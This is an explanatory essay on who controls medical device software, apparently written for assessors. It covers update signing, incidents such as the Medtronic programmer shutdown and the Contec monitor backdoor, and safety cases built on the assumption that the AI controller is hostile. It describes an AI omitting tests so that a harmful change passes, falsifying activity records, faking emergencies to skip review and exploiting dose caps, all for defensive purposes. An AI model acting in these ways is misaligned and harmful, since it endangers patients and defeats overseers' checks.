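A supervisor can restrain an AI only while the supervisor's own software is intact. Suppose a pump keeps its dose cap, decision unit, basal programme and log in memory that the manufacturer can rewrite. One update could delete the cap, make the decision unit accept every command, set the basal rate to zero and fill the log with false records of normal deliveries. Anyone who can change a device's software can therefore disable every software safeguard, but not hardware such as a pacemaker's separate rate limiter.

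Banning updates would leave dangerous flaws in place, but a designer can decide how many parties have to agree before a device accepts one.

### How a signed update works

Manufacturers protect updates with digital signatures. A typical process has seven steps:

1. Engineers write the new code, and a build server turns it into the file that the device will run.
2. A program calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
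3. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that it should keep in tamper-resistant hardware.
4. The file and signature travel to the device through the internet, a phone app or a clinic's programmer.
5. The device calculates the hash itself and checks the signature with a public key stored at the factory. The public key can check signatures but can't create them.
6. The device confirms that the version is newer than its current one and writes the file to a spare area of memory.
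7. The device checks the signature again and restarts with the new software. If that software doesn't start properly, the device goes back to the old copy.

An outsider who takes over the network or the download server still can't install anything, because the check in the fifth step fails without the private key. But a valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed the file. The device accepts a signed update that deletes the dose cap just as it accepts a signed security fix, so whoever holds the key can make any update pass the check on every device that relies on that key.

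Someone who can change the code before the third step doesn't even need the key, because the manufacturer will sign the altered file itself.

### When an AI writes the update

A signature doesn't protect the stage where an AI helps write device software. Chase and colleagues point out that AI-generated code could contain bugs that people rarely write. Many security tools look for well-known patterns, so they might miss these bugs.

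The risk grows as the AI takes over more steps. If the AI only writes code, separate tests and reviewers may catch a harmful change. If it also writes the tests, it can leave out the test that the change would fail. If it can release updates too, an update's signature shows only that the AI approved its own work. The agents that METR investigated falsified parts of their activity records, so a manufacturer shouldn't rely on release records that the AI can edit.

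A manufacturer can keep the signing key out of the AI's reach and assign testing to people or systems that had no part in writing the code. A second team can also build the same source code on separate machines and check that its file has the same hash as the original build. This catches a compromised build server, but not a harmful change in the source code, because both builds would include it. People should read every line of the code that enforces safety limits. That is realistic only if the code is short, which is another reason to keep it separate from the treatment software.

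### Medtronic turns off its update network

Clinics use Medtronic's CareLink programmers to adjust implanted heart devices. The programmers downloaded their own updates from a company network through a VPN, an encrypted connection, but SecurityWeek reported that they didn't check they were still connected to the VPN before a download began. According to Medtronic's *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018), the flaws might have let someone install software that wasn't Medtronic's. Davis reported 34,000 affected devices in *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts*.

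Medtronic cut the programmers off from the network in October 2018, with FDA's approval. Its staff then had to take each update to each programmer on a secured USB drive. If each visit took half an hour, installing one update on all 34,000 programmers would take 17,000 hours. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019) describes a security update that staff were still installing by hand in September 2019. The network came back in January 2020, more than 15 months after the shutdown, and Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020) told customers they could reconnect their programmers.

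Medtronic said it knew of no attack or patient harm, and the only serious disagreement was over the timing of its response. The company published bulletins about the flaws in February and June 2018. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, who discovered the flaws, publicly criticised its response that August. Medtronic left the network on until October, when a further review found that an attacker could exploit some of the flaws remotely.

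Clinics could still adjust implants during the shutdown because the programmers didn't need a network connection to do so. The shutdown was a reasonable use of an operator's power, but a hostile operator could use the same power to withhold an urgent patch. Installing updates in person by USB offered no protection against Medtronic, which both wrote the software and sent the person who installed it.

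### Two readings of the Contec monitor

The CMS8000, a monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, displays a patient's vital signs. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reported that the monitor's firmware could fetch files from a fixed internet address and overwrite the monitor's software. The address belonged to a university, and the monitor also sent patient data there. CISA considered the function very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism because it didn't verify the files, track versions or record what it replaced. A hospital therefore couldn't know what software its monitor was running.

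The security company Claroty took a monitor apart and disagreed, according to SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*. The operator's manual gives the address as the default for a hospital's central monitoring system. Claroty concluded that the function was a badly designed updater with no sign of malicious intent, and that someone had to press a button on the monitor to start it.

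CISA revised its advisory the next month. The revision, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, states that a person triggers the function by trying to update the monitor from its menu, and credits Claroty with reporting a similar function elsewhere in the firmware. It still describes the original function as a possible backdoor. Neither CISA nor FDA knew of any attack that used it.

Claroty's explanation of the address is persuasive, because a company hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to print its address in the manual. But both sides agree that the function lets whoever controls that address replace the monitor's software. A hospital therefore needs to know Contec's intent to decide whether to trust the company, but not to decide whether to leave the monitor connected.

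One trial version of Contec's patch left the network connection off at startup, but the suspect function turned it back on. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the final patch removed networking altogether, so staff can read the monitor only at the bedside.

FDA's warning letter *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025) describes weak quality control at the company. Contec had failed to apply its risk management procedure properly to the CMS8000's software, and its recall letter to customers included a paragraph that was missing from the copy it gave FDA. FDA moved to stop the company's devices at the US border. The warning letter is consistent with Claroty's account of careless engineering, but it doesn't settle the question of intent. In May 2026, US senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made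 devices cleared before 29 March 2023, when a US law on device cybersecurity took effect. A review that selects devices by country would miss monitors with the same design made elsewhere.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

The Argus II gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which passed signals through the glasses to electrodes on the retina. Its US maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Strickland and Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that more than 350 people had the company's implants, and that some had struggled to get repairs or information.

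Second Sight said that after the layoffs it couldn't maintain its earlier level of support. The disagreement is over what a company in financial trouble owes people who have its implants in their eyes.

The implant depended on the external processor, so a patient whose processor broke could lose their artificial vision even if the implant still worked. No attacker or harmful command was involved. Update signing can make this kind of abandonment worse. If a device accepts only software signed by its maker, no other company can repair that software after the maker is gone, unless someone else has the signing key.

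### The Newag trains

A dispute over Polish trains raises the possibility that their manufacturer, Newag, used its software to shut out competitors. Newag sold Impuls passenger trains to several regional railways. One railway hired an independent workshop, SPS, to service eleven trains, and some wouldn't start afterwards. SPS brought in security researchers from Dragon Sector.

According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, an account critical of the company, the analysis found that the software disabled trains under conditions such as standing still for more than 21 days or being at an independent workshop. One train stopped working on 21 November and 21 December each year and recovered on the first of the next month. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the analysis trustworthy.

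In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025), Newag denies ever adding anything to cause breakdowns or block competitors. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and unreliable trains would damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a software licence, and says hacking could have caused various faults.

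Hackers are unlikely to have introduced the locks. SPS hired Dragon Sector because trains already wouldn't start, and the group said in a statement quoted by Railway Technology that the trains still ran their original software. Woźniak reports that Newag itself said in its copyright lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. The evidence is therefore strong that the locks existed, but weaker on who wrote them and why. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reported that Polish authorities had taken up the matter. Newag says the antitrust office had declined to open a case in 2022. The company has sued SPS and the researchers for about 11.5 million złoty in two courts, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*.

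Two details matter for medical devices. Dragon Sector said nobody could update these trains remotely, so a ban on remote updates wouldn't have helped if the locks were already in the software the manufacturer supplied. The researchers also freed most trains by changing stored values rather than the software, because changed software would have needed a new certificate. This didn't work for the train with the date-based lock, so they left it unrepaired. The certification requirement, which normally protects passengers, had kept the lock in place. An independent engineer who finds a harmful function in an insulin pump could face the same obstacle.

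### Ways to divide control

The table compares six ways to keep one party from having complete control over a device's software.

| Method | Mainly stops | What gets past it | Cost when a patch is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two parties | One employee, AI system or intruder with a single key | Two parties that collude or make the same mistake | Hours or days for the second review |
| Physical presence for changes to safety settings | A hijacked controller or hostile operator acting remotely | Harmful changes that a clinician installs in good faith | Weeks or months of visits |
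| Public log of releases | An operator that secretly sends one patient different software | A harmful release sent openly to everyone | Seconds, or days if people must inspect it first |
| Protection against old versions | An outsider or controller that reinstalls a version with a known flaw | A harmful new version | None for the patch, but a bad patch is harder to undo |
| Spare keys with a third party | An operator that withdraws its service | Misuse by the third party | None while the operator is active; possibly weeks after it disappears |
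| Separate teams for the controller and its limits | A controller, or its developers, trying to loosen its limits | Managers who direct both teams | Little, unless the patch affects both |

Two-party approval works only if the device itself requires both signatures. If a company server collects the approvals and then signs with a single key, anyone with that key can skip the approvals.

Requiring two signatures also lets one absent person delay a patch. Suppose each key holder has a 95% chance of being available within an hour and a 1% chance of approving a particular harmful update, independently of the others. If there are two holders and both must sign, the patch goes out within the hour 90% of the time, and a harmful update gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If any two of three holders can sign, the figures are 99% and about three in 10,000. The three-holder arrangement is usually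 better because it gives up little security for much more speed. But these figures assume the holders decide independently, so they don't hold if the holders are copies of one AI model or employees of one company under pressure. An independent testing laboratory would be a better second signatory, provided it had the skill and time to examine the code.

A public log is an append-only list of the hashes of every release. The device installs an update only if it comes with proof that the update's hash is in the log. A common design arranges the hashes in a tree to keep the proof short. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which even an implant could check without an internet connection. The log's operator could show the device one list and the public another, so independent witnesses should also sign the log. The log doesn't show whether a release is harmful,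 so someone still has to obtain the software and study it, as Dragon Sector did with the trains.

If a hostile new owner took over the company and released a bad update, a device that refuses older software would refuse the last good version, leaving the patient stuck with the bad one. To prevent this, the designer could store one trusted older version and let a clinician restore it in person. The designer also needs to protect the version counter, because a hostile update could raise it to its maximum, and the device would then reject every later update as old.

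If a company like Second Sight had used signed software, a third party with spare keys could have helped, but the new maintainer would also have needed the source code, build tools, test equipment and a licence to change the software. Woźniak suggests that public buyers insist on documentation, source code and permission for others to modify it. Newag, which disagrees with him about nearly everything else, also says that railways should settle software licences in their purchase contracts. A hospital should ask for these terms before it buys, when it has the most bargaining power. Splitting the spare key among several holders would make it harder for the third party to become a new insider threat.

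If one team maintains the device's limits and another maintains its controller, each team needs its own key and its own area of memory. The device accepts changes to the limits only with the limits team's key, and controller updates can't write to the area that holds them. Controller updates must also be unable to change the code that enforces this division. If both teams use the same AI to write their code, the division is much weaker than it appears on the organisation chart.

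### When a patch is urgent

Delaying an update can harm patients, just as a bad update can. Suppose a service has 100,000 patients and a flaw harms one of them each day. Suppose also that one update in 500 contains a mistake that would harm 5,000 patients, and that an independent review would catch 80% of such mistakes.

harm avoided by review = 1/500 × 5,000 × 0.8 = 8 patients

With these invented figures, the review is worth waiting for if it takes less than eight days. If the flaw harmed ten patients a day, the review would have to take less than about 19 hours.

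The calculation treats bad updates as accidents, but a hostile operator or AI could declare an emergency to avoid the review. An emergency route therefore shouldn't accept new software with fewer signatures. It could instead trigger an action already built into the device, such as disconnecting the controller and starting the stored basal programme. Medtronic and Contec both dealt with flaws in their devices by removing a connection, which is quicker to check than new code. One party can be allowed to trigger the fallback alone if the fallback is good.

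Physical presence is the hardest requirement to meet in an emergency, so it should cover only the safety settings and the code that enforces them. The treatment software can then receive patches over the air. US rules let manufacturers get FDA's agreement in advance to some changes to AI devices, which saves regulatory time but doesn't divide control over the key.

### Should patients hold the keys?

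People built their own closed-loop insulin systems before any company sold a comparable one in the US. They connected small computers running open-source software such as OpenAPS to older Medtronic pumps, through the same unlocked command link that the FDA treated as a security flaw in 2019.

Good evidence shows that open-source insulin dosing can work. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of 97 people. After 24 weeks, those using the open-source system spent about 14 percentage points more time with their glucose in the target range than those who had a pump and a sensor but no automation, and neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. The trial used a newer pump and gave participants professional support, so it supports the algorithm but does not support leaving a radio link open. In 2023 the FDA cleared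 Tidepool Loop, which grew out of one of the home-built systems.

Manufacturers make a reasonable case that locked devices are safer. They can test one combination of pump, sensor and software thoroughly, trace a fault to its cause and send everyone the same patch. Most patients can't judge dosing code. In 2019 the FDA warned about a patient who needed treatment for an insulin overdose while using unauthorised software that repeatedly read glucose as too high.

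This argument assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy and will stay in business. Newag similarly argues for keeping others out of train software, and recommends seals on service connectors. Seals would deter tampering but also hinder the kind of inspection that uncovered the locks.

Separating authentication from the choice of controller reduces the disagreement between manufacturers and patients. A pump could reject all commands from strangers and still let the patient choose the controller, by pressing a button on the pump to approve that controller's key. The pump's hard limits and fallback would stay in force whichever controller the patient chose. A patient could then leave an operator they no longer trusted without opening the pump to everyone within radio range.

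The patient's key should not be able to lift the hard limits, because a thief, an abusive partner or a persuasive AI system could get the patient to use it. Some patients would still want that power, particularly those whose insulin needs fall outside the factory range. They could get a higher limit at a clinic, but a patient who has to wait three weeks for an appointment may reasonably feel that someone else still controls the pump.

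## Meeting regulators' requirements and checking the evidence

A manufacturer can meet the main US and European security rules for medical devices without considering that its own controller might be the adversary. The rules focus on unauthorised access, but a controller that orders a harmful dose with a valid key is authorised. Several requirements would still restrain such a controller, provided that assessors treat it as untrusted.

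### Section 524B

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA treats a device as able to connect if it has a Bluetooth radio, a USB port or, for an implant, a magnetic link to a clinic's programmer, so nearly every modern pump or pacemaker qualifies.

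A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws
- list the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

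Related systems include the manufacturer's update servers, but the manufacturer usually both runs those servers and writes the documents describing their security. Its duty to release patches gives it a legal reason to keep the ability to change the device's software.

### FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance

FDA replaced its cybersecurity guidance of 27 June 2025 with the current edition on 3 February 2026. The main change is that its references now point to a quality management regulation that took effect on 2 February, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*. The new edition adds no technical cybersecurity requirements, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026).

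FDA's guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), an article by lawyers in Bloomberg Government, notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. Two pumps with very different protection against their controllers could therefore both comply. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow the guidance, because FDA reviews applications with it in mind. FDA's manual for inspectors has also included a section on cybersecurity since February 2026, according to the consulting firm Exponent (2026).

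FDA defines cybersecurity as preventing "unauthorized access, modification, misuse or denial of use" and the unauthorised use of information. "Unauthorized" more naturally applies to the whole quoted phrase, so the definition probably doesn't cover a controller that misuses valid access, although "misuse" could be read to include it. FDA also advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It doesn't recommend extending that assumption to the controller, though a manufacturer could easily do so.

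Some of FDA's technical advice also works well against an untrusted controller. FDA notes that cryptographic authentication doesn't establish that data is valid, and recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits. It also recommends least privilege, giving each user or program only the access it needs. In its example, someone who steals a patient's credential shouldn't be able to change medication doses. For operations where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, FDA recommends also requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch. This last measure is especially valuable because a remote controller can't press a switch.

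FDA's advice to store security logs off the device needs adapting. Doing so preserves the logs if the device fails or someone tampers with it, but the operator can rewrite any logs sent to its own servers.

FDA's advice on modifications is the least suitable for an AI controller. FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections unchanged among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so manufacturers can submit much less security documentation for them. This is reasonable when the threat is an outside attacker, because a new dosing formula doesn't give attackers a new way in. But a new algorithm can turn a harmless controller into a dangerous one, so the shorter review is adequate only if the device's limits hold whatever the controller does.

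### Guidance on AI and planned changes

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers threats such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to fool a model. These threats are important, but they are mostly ways for an attacker to make a model harm its users.

FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, is more relevant to the operator's power. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

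The plan limits what the manufacturer may legally release, but the device doesn't enforce that limit. A pump that accepts any update signed by the manufacturer will install one that goes beyond the plan. An assessor should therefore treat the plan as evidence of the manufacturer's intentions, and look elsewhere to establish what it is able to do.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. Devices that deliver energy or substances must also have suitable means of preventing the accidental release of dangerous amounts. A good dose cap would meet this requirement and also stop some deliberate overdoses, but the requirement covers only accidental release. The regulation puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class, so an independent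 body must assess them before they go on sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device requiring independent conformity assessment. Its article on robustness and cybersecurity requires these systems to be resilient to errors and faults, which manufacturers can address with backup plans, and to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or outputs. The latter duty doesn't cover deliberate changes an operator makes to its own system, because the operator isn't a third party.

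The article on human oversight is more useful against an untrusted controller because it doesn't depend on who caused the problem. It requires that a person be able to disregard or override the AI's output and bring the system to a safe stop. The assessor should check that the stop control acts directly on the pump, not through the controller's app.

These duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. Either way, they don't apply in 2026, so a manufacturer that cites the Act that year is describing its preparations for them.

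### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

The most direct official advice about AI controllers concerns industrial plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in a power station or waterworks.

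The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. This warning is about error, so it applies whatever one assumes about an AI's aims. Models have improved in the past year, and one narrowly beat a conventional insulin controller in the DiabAgent simulations. But a model with a better average score may still make a rare and dangerous mistake.

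CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI's active control when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. This recommendation suits a refinery where an AI proposes a few changes a day, but not an insulin controller that acts every five minutes.

The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which a plant automatically returns to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. They don't suggest values, which would differ from plant to plant. Detecting when a threshold has been crossed requires measurements that don't come from the controller.

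The agencies recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. This would help an investigator tell whether the AI or a doctor ordered a dose. The agencies also advise plants to send data out to an AI without giving it a lasting connection back into the control network. This works well for an AI that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, but an AI that controls equipment needs a way to send commands.

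### MITRE's advice on privileges and guardrails

For medical devices, Chase and colleagues at MITRE recommend least privilege for AI agents and subsystems. A dosing model might then be able to order insulin but not change the dose cap, read the signing keys or edit the log. The model could still do harm with its remaining access, because it must be able to order insulin to do its job.

They also suggest guardrails, which are programs that watch for unexpected inputs or behaviour, and testing by experts who try to make the AI misbehave. They warn that guardrails can't guarantee full control and that there may be no good way to measure how well they work. A manufacturer that relies on a guardrail to prevent overdoses should therefore have another dose limit that doesn't depend on it.

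Chase and colleagues distinguish locked AI, which finishes learning before release, from adaptive AI, which continues to learn in use. Locked AI is easier to assess because each version can be tested against a fixed set of data. An adaptive system may not be tested this way, and it can learn from corrupted data. Stored notes like DiabAgent's make the distinction less clear because they can also change a controller's behaviour. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of everything that can change that behaviour, including the controller's instructions and notes.

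### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends one. Setting out each claim beside its evidence makes gaps easier to find than in long test reports.

For a device with an untrusted controller, an assessor should demand at least these four claims:

| Claim | Evidence to request | Evidence that isn't enough |
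|---|---|---|
| Limits exist and hold for any sequence of commands | Design documents, a formal proof of the limiting logic and measurements at the actuator | Records of normal doses |
| The controller can't alter the limits | A list of every key, mode and update that can change them, and a penetration test from the controller's position | A test by an outsider with no access |
| The fallback works without the controller | Tests with the controller disconnected, and with it connected but ordering nothing, plus simulations of patients on the stored settings | A test of a brief connection failure |
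| Logs are independent | Design documents, a comparison with measured delivery, and a copy that the operator can't rewrite | A log supplied by the operator |

In a penetration test, skilled testers try to find and exploit a system's weaknesses. They should begin with the controller's valid credentials and try to exceed its limits, because testers who begin outside the system and fail to get in learn little about what the controller could do.

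FDA recommends that each penetration test report describe the testers' independence and expertise, along with the test's scope, duration, methods and results. It also recommends submitting an outside firm's original report, which prevents the manufacturer from passing on only a favourable summary. The scope deserves the closest reading, because a test cannot reveal flaws in the parts it excludes. Chase and colleagues point out that manufacturers may struggle to test cloud services that another company runs. Evidence about those services will often be weak, so the most important safety claims are better based on hardware that the assessor can test directly.

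Flaws can remain even when a test finds none. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but only for the design that the engineers modelled. If the proof assumes that a pump's counter never resets, but the counter resets when the battery is changed, the proof doesn't apply to that pump. Measurements on production devices help engineers check whether the model matches the real device.

Regulatory approval is no substitute for reading this evidence. The FDA recommends testing for built-in credentials, but the FL-100 headset it approved in December 2025 had one that could override safety limits. The guidance in force at the time presumably recommended the same test, since the 2026 update added no technical requirements. Either the testing missed the credential or nobody did a suitable test.

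### Why failure rates mislead

Safety engineers usually estimate how often a harmful event will occur and how serious it would be. The FDA considers this method unsuitable for security because past data and models can't establish how likely a cybersecurity incident is. It recommends a separate security assessment based on exploitability (how easily someone could use a weakness).

FDA gives the example of a software fault that a clinician triggers by accident. The fault may appear so rarely that safety assessors accept it. An adversary could look for the same fault, learn what triggers it and make it happen continuously.

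Large numbers of successful tests can mislead in the same way. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an AI controller completes 300,000 simulated nights without an overdose, and real nights resemble the simulated ones, the overdose rate is probably below one in 100,000 per night. But the simulations could still miss a rare combination of events that defeats the pump's dose cap. If one combination in ten billion does so, and each simulated night tries one at random, the 300,000 nights have only a 0.003% chance of including it. An honest controller would probably never encounter that combination either, but a hostile one that worked it out and could bring those events about could use it every night.

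The FDA suggests that manufacturers either assume the worst about exploitability or justify a lower estimate. For an untrusted controller, the worst case is that it sends the most harmful sequence of commands the device will accept, so the assessor works out how much harm that sequence could do. Failure rates are still useful for faults that the controller can neither cause nor detect, such as a random crack in a gear.

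A device with good limits can pass even if the assessor always assumes the worst. A device whose only protection was a well-behaved controller would not. With good limits, the worst sequence of commands the device permits might cause a bad night rather than a death, and the assessor can weigh that harm against the benefit of better glucose control.

### Reviewing a hypothetical insulin system

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an insulin pump managed by a language model. The model runs on the manufacturer's servers and sends a command through the patient's phone every five minutes. The pump's main chip handles communication, while a separate safety chip drives the motor and limits insulin beyond the stored basal rate to 10 units in any rolling four-hour period, enough for a large meal. Each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL.

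In this review, a claim is supported if the evidence for it would still hold if the controller were hostile. It is unsupported if such evidence could exist but the manufacturer hasn't supplied it. It is untestable if no available test could establish it.

| Manufacturer's claim | Evidence supplied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never exceeds 10 extra units in four hours | Circuit diagrams, a formal proof of the counting logic, and bench measurements that include restarts | Supported |
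| The cap prevents dangerous overdoses | No overdoses in 300,000 simulated nights with the AI in control | Unsupported |
| The AI can't change the cap | Diagrams showing that the main chip can't write to the cap's memory, and a three-week outside test using the AI's credentials | Supported |
| The manufacturer can't change the cap remotely | A written assurance; the testers didn't examine the update server | Unsupported |
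| Treatment continues if the AI disconnects | Three-day bench tests of the stored basal programme, including blocked tubes and weak batteries | Supported |
| The pump responds if a connected AI withholds insulin | Tests of lost connections only | Unsupported |
| Investigators can reconstruct every dose without the manufacturer | Records signed by the safety chip, which the pump deletes after seven days; the only later copy is on the manufacturer's server | Unsupported |
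| The AI will never deliberately order a harmful dose | The simulated nights and the AI's explanations of its doses | Untestable |
| The manufacturer will run the service for ten years | A contract and the company's accounts | Untestable |

The evidence that the AI can't change the cap is strong because the testers found no way for it to do so, and the diagrams also show that the main chip has no connection through which it could write to the cap's memory. The assessor should open a production pump to confirm that it matches the diagrams.

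The overdose claim has the most serious problem. Ten extra units could lower this patient's glucose by 500 mg/dL if they hadn't eaten, which would kill them long before the insulin took full effect. The cap works as designed, but it allows enough insulin for a large meal, and that much can be fatal when the patient hasn't eaten. The simulated nights tested the AI's behaviour, not the cap. Replacing the AI in the simulation with a program that searches for the most harmful doses the pump permits would expose the problem quickly.

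The manufacturer could require the patient to press a button on the pump before any large dose, with the pump itself displaying the amount. Between presses, the AI might be allowed only 1 extra unit in total. Leaving aside food, exercise and earlier insulin, a hostile AI could then lower a sleeping patient's glucose from 120 to 70 mg/dL. This limit would also make the AI worse at treating high glucose at night. A patient asleep at 250 would need 2.6 units to reach 120, but 1 unit would bring them down only to 200. The safety chip could allow more insulin when its own sensor reading was high, though the patient would then depend on that sensor being accurate.

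The assurance about remote changes might be true, but it comes from the party it is meant to restrain. The manufacturer could provide design documents showing that the safety chip accepts no change to its cap or its software unless someone is physically present. The outside testers could then repeat their tests with access to the update server and a valid signing key.

To test how the pump responds when the AI withholds insulin, the manufacturer could leave the AI connected, have it order no insulin for a night, and measure how long the pump takes to raise an alarm and start the stored basal programme. The pump could also send signed copies of its logs to the patient or the hospital. The manufacturer couldn't forge those records without the safety chip's key, and deleting its own copy would no longer destroy the evidence.

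No number of nights without a harmful order can show that the AI will never deliberately cause harm, particularly if the model can recognise a test. The AI's explanations don't help much because it writes them itself. Testing is still worth doing because one harmful order could disprove the claim that the AI will never deliberately cause harm. The manufacturer's future is also uncertain, as any company's is, and even honest financial accounts can't guarantee ten years of service.

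When a manufacturer makes an untestable claim, it is better for the assessor to remove it and see which other claims depend on it than to reject the device automatically. Without the promise of ten years' service, the patient still has a stored basal programme, though the assessor should ask whether the pump can work with another company's controller. But the claim that the patient is safe from an overdose has no support other than the promise about the AI's intentions.

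The FDA might well question the missing test of the update server, since its guidance covers the whole update path. It is less likely to request a test in which a properly connected AI withholds insulin, because that test involves no unauthorised access. A hospital that wants the results of that test should make them a condition of buying the pump.
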